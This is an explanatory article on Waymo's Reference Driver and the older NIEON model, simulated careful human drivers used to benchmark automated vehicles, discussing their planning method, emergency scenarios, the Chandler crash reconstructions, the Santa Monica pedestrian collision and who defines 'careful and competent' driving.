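When the total reaches 1, the simulated driver makes a new plan. This takes two seconds if a distant hazard adds 0.1 at every step, but only 0.4 seconds if a closer one adds 0.5. In one simulation, a car 1.5 seconds ahead braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to reach the threshold and 0.2 to move a foot between the pedals, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

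To make the new plan, the program draws 100 random sequences of steering and acceleration, keeps the ten best, draws another 100 similar to those, and does this ten times. The plan can involve braking, swerving or both. If the danger persists, surprise builds up again and the driver replans.

### How this differs from a learned reward

The best plan is the one with the lowest expected free energy, which is

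G = −Σ (average of ln p(o) + information gained)

The sum runs over the next six seconds. Here o is what the driver would observe, and p(o) is high for the observations the driver prefers.

The term ln p(o) serves as a reward function. For speed, p is a bell curve centred on the desired speed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, so driving 1 m/s too slowly lowers the reward by 2. For acceleration, the standard deviation is 0.1 m/s², so braking at 1 m/s² lowers it by 50. The standard deviations determine the weights on squared features. IRL could in principle infer these weights from recordings, but Schumann and colleagues tuned them by hand, along with other parameters, until the model behaved like the people in their data.

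The other difference is the information term, which favours plans that reduce the driver's uncertainty, such as moving over to see past a parked van. Schumann and colleagues found that removing it made no significant difference in the tests except to reaction times behind a braking car, and they concede that the model would then resemble an existing kind of engineering planner. Most of the model's human-like behaviour in these tests seems to come from the limits on sight, reaction and planning. A benchmark for human driving needs those limits, although an automated vehicle's planner has no reason to copy them.

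Recordings of ordinary traffic would also be a poor source for such a benchmark because they contain few emergencies. Schumann and colleagues tested a leading machine-learned prediction model on one of their scenarios, and it did not match the human drivers well.

### Three emergencies

In the first scenario, a car ahead brakes hard. Across 896 simulations, the model reacted later when the initial gap was longer and braked harder when a crash was closer, as people do. It also tended to brake at low speeds and swerve at high ones, but the published studies of human drivers are not detailed enough to check whether people do the same.

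In the second scenario, an oncoming car drifts across the centre line. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, had tested people's responses to this in a Leeds driving simulator, with 21 or 22 drivers for each of three angles. When the car crossed steeply, most drivers escaped towards the opposite lane. When it crossed at a shallow angle, most passed it on the side nearest the road's edge. At the middle angle, most crashed. Like the drivers, the model usually crashed at the middle angle, in 82 per cent of simulations, compared with 6 per cent at the shallow one.

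The model suggests that people crash here because they can't tell whether the other car will keep coming or return to its lane, so no escape looks safe until it is too late. When the researchers removed the random variation from the predicted futures, the simulated driver avoided every crash. It was lucky that swerving early worked, though, because a driver who does so may hit an oncoming car that returns to its lane.

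The model was less accurate about timing. It usually steered at least half a second later than people did when the oncoming car came over only slightly. Its reaction times also varied less than people's, because every simulation used the same settings.

These two scenarios are weak tests because the researchers had tuned 13 parameters to fit them. The third is a better test because they kept the same settings. In it, a car turns right on red into the driver's path, as in a simulator study by Ziraldo and colleagues in Canada. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones, and it crashed often in the version where people crashed often. However, the researchers had added a rule for this scenario that the turning car should give way. Without it, the simulated driver reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash. So the model carries over to new situations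 only if someone first specifies what drivers there expect of each other.

### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

The main published comparison between a Waymo and a simulated human uses NIEON. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) started from the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them, and 72 met the study's conditions. The researchers then put Waymo's software in place of the drivers involved. SAE published the study in April 2026, but Waymo had circulated the results in 2022, so the results are for old software.

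The comparison with NIEON covers only cases where the software had to respond to someone else's mistake and could have affected the outcome. In 20 of these 36 cases, the simulated Waymo avoided the crash without any emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early, which left 16 conflicts.

| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Crashes remaining | 4 | 6 |
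| Reduction in serious injury risk (%) | 93 | 84 |

A difference of two crashes is too small to show much. The injury figures are more persuasive, because injury risk was lower with the Waymo in all six conflicts where NIEON crashed. In all six, a vehicle turned left across the driver's path, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to react before the collision. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the Waymo's advantage mainly to its earlier response.

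The simulated human takes over only when the conflict begins, at whatever speed the Waymo was travelling. This isolates the emergency response, but NIEON's results still depend on how cautiously the Waymo was driving beforehand. In one of the six crashes, the original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while the Waymo drove at the limit. NIEON therefore started at the higher speed, hit the turning vehicle without braking, and had a slightly higher injury risk than in the real crash, which was fatal.

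### A child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly in front of that car, behind a stopped SUV. She had minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her. The company's "peer-reviewed model" predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so that collision would have had more than five times as much energy.

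Waymo did not name the model. It was probably NIEON, which represents exactly such a driver and whose method for predicting reaction times had appeared in a journal in 2024, whereas the Reference Driver's paper came out five months after the collision. The published Reference Driver would also have been a poor choice because, according to Schumann and colleagues, it does not yet reproduce how people perceive motion across the driver's path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street.

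The 14 mph figure implies that the simulated driver had barely begun to brake. With NIEON's braking values, slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 0.3 seconds and about 2.1 metres, while slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 4.1 metres. If the car braked as hard as the model, it therefore started about 2 metres, or a quarter of a second, sooner. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner, and the car hit the girl at 6 mph rather than the simulated 14.

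A lower approach speed would have made a large difference too. Suppose the simulated driver takes one second to react, which would put the girl 9.7 metres ahead when she came into view. The same driver, reacting and braking in the same way, would have hit her at these speeds:

| Approach speed (mph) | Impact speed (mph) |
|---|---|
| 17 | 14 |
| 16 | 11 |
| 15 | 7 |
| 14 | Stops just short |

With a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, the last two figures become about 8 and 2 mph. So driving 2 mph slower would have helped the simulated human almost as much as the car's faster response helped the car. But if Waymo used NIEON as in the Chandler study, the simulated human started at the Waymo's speed of 17 mph, so the comparison can't show whether a careful driver would have been going that fast.

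The car was within the legal speed limit. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of one with a 15 mph limit. It confirms the car's speed of 17 mph but does not give its speed at impact. NHTSA (2026) opened its own inquiry and noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Many parents would have driven very slowly there, whatever the limit. NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough before the girl appeared, which Waymo's comparison does not address.

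### Who decides what counts as careful

Waymo describes the Reference Driver as a benchmark for a "careful and competent" driver, a phrase that also appears in international guidance on testing automated vehicles. A 2023 survey, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, interprets careful as noticing risks in time and competent as handling the car well, but warns that a driver who is too careful holds up traffic. Data on human driving can't determine what the phrase means, because someone has to decide how much delay a given amount of safety is worth, as an engineer does when choosing a planner's weights.

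The Reference Driver's settings are fitted to how people behave in experiments and on the road, including their crashes. With the oncoming car at the middle angle, the simulated driver crashed 82 per cent of the time, so a vehicle that crashed about that often would match the benchmark. That rate may fairly describe what attentive people achieve, but that doesn't mean regulators should accept it from a machine. When the researchers let the simulated driver consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate at that angle fell to 52 per cent. Either version could serve as the standard, and the choice would change which vehicles pass.

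In some situations, the Reference Driver may be easier to beat than the older model, NIEON, because it has to choose a manoeuvre and can choose badly, while NIEON gets the best of three. The paper compares the Reference Driver with people in three scenarios but not with NIEON, so it doesn't show how often this matters.

Some critics think any human standard is too low. Streetsblog SF (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unpleasant concept. A sober driver who never looks away is at least a higher standard than the average driver. Scanlon and colleagues cite Kalra and Groves, who found that putting slightly better-than-human vehicles on the road early would benefit society more than waiting for much better ones. That finding supports a modest standard for allowing vehicles on the road, provided developers keep improving them afterwards.

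Waymo's involvement in the benchmark is a more practical concern. Four of the seven people who wrote the Reference Driver paper work at the company, as do all four who wrote the Chandler study. Waymo also selects the test situations, runs the simulations and decides which results to publish. This does not mean that the results are wrong, but small choices can affect them. The Reference Driver is particularly sensitive to λ, which sets how quickly surprise adds up, and to the penalty for a collision. A developer could make its vehicle look better by slightly slowing the simulated human's reactions.

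Publishing the model is a good answer to that suspicion, because anyone can now download the code, check the settings and rerun the three scenarios. Automation also removes the hand-marking that NIEON needed, which left room for judgement in every case. Waymo says it is working with regulators and standards bodies such as SAE to agree on how to use such models. A standard that several companies and a regulator had agreed in advance would be much harder to skew than one company's internal test.

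The licence allows research, teaching and publication, including benchmarking in research papers, but not commercial use. A rival would presumably need Waymo's permission to approve its own vehicles with the Reference Driver, which is awkward for a shared standard. To repeat a comparison like the one for Santa Monica, outsiders would need the car's recordings as well as the code, so that they could reconstruct when the girl came into view.

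### Before there is anything to avoid

A collision test starts when something has already gone wrong, so it measures little of how a vehicle behaves the rest of the time. For example, the robotaxi that misled a family waiting at the kerb could have passed any test of emergency braking. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue that simulated testing in general concentrates on avoiding collisions and neglects the rest of good driving.

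The Reference Driver can't yet represent the people in such an encounter, because it assumes that other road users don't react to what it does. Schumann and colleagues say that a later version might signal to them by sounding the horn, flashing the headlights or moving over in the lane. Waymo announced that the model can also represent drivers who anticipate trouble and avoid it. The paper's three scenarios all begin with another driver's sudden mistake, so they don't test that ability much.

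Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, propose using surprise to measure how predictable a road user is to others, and engineers could apply this to automated vehicles. One common measure of surprise is −ln P, where P is the probability that an observer gave to a movement beforehand. Suppose the driver behind a robotaxi thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will slow down for a red light and a 2 per cent chance that it will brake hard on an empty road. Slowing for the light scores 0.5 and braking hard scores 3.9, whether or not the driver hits the robotaxi. Developers could compute this for every mile a fleet drives, but they would need a good model of what the people around the car expect, and people may expect a car with no one at the wheel to behave differently.
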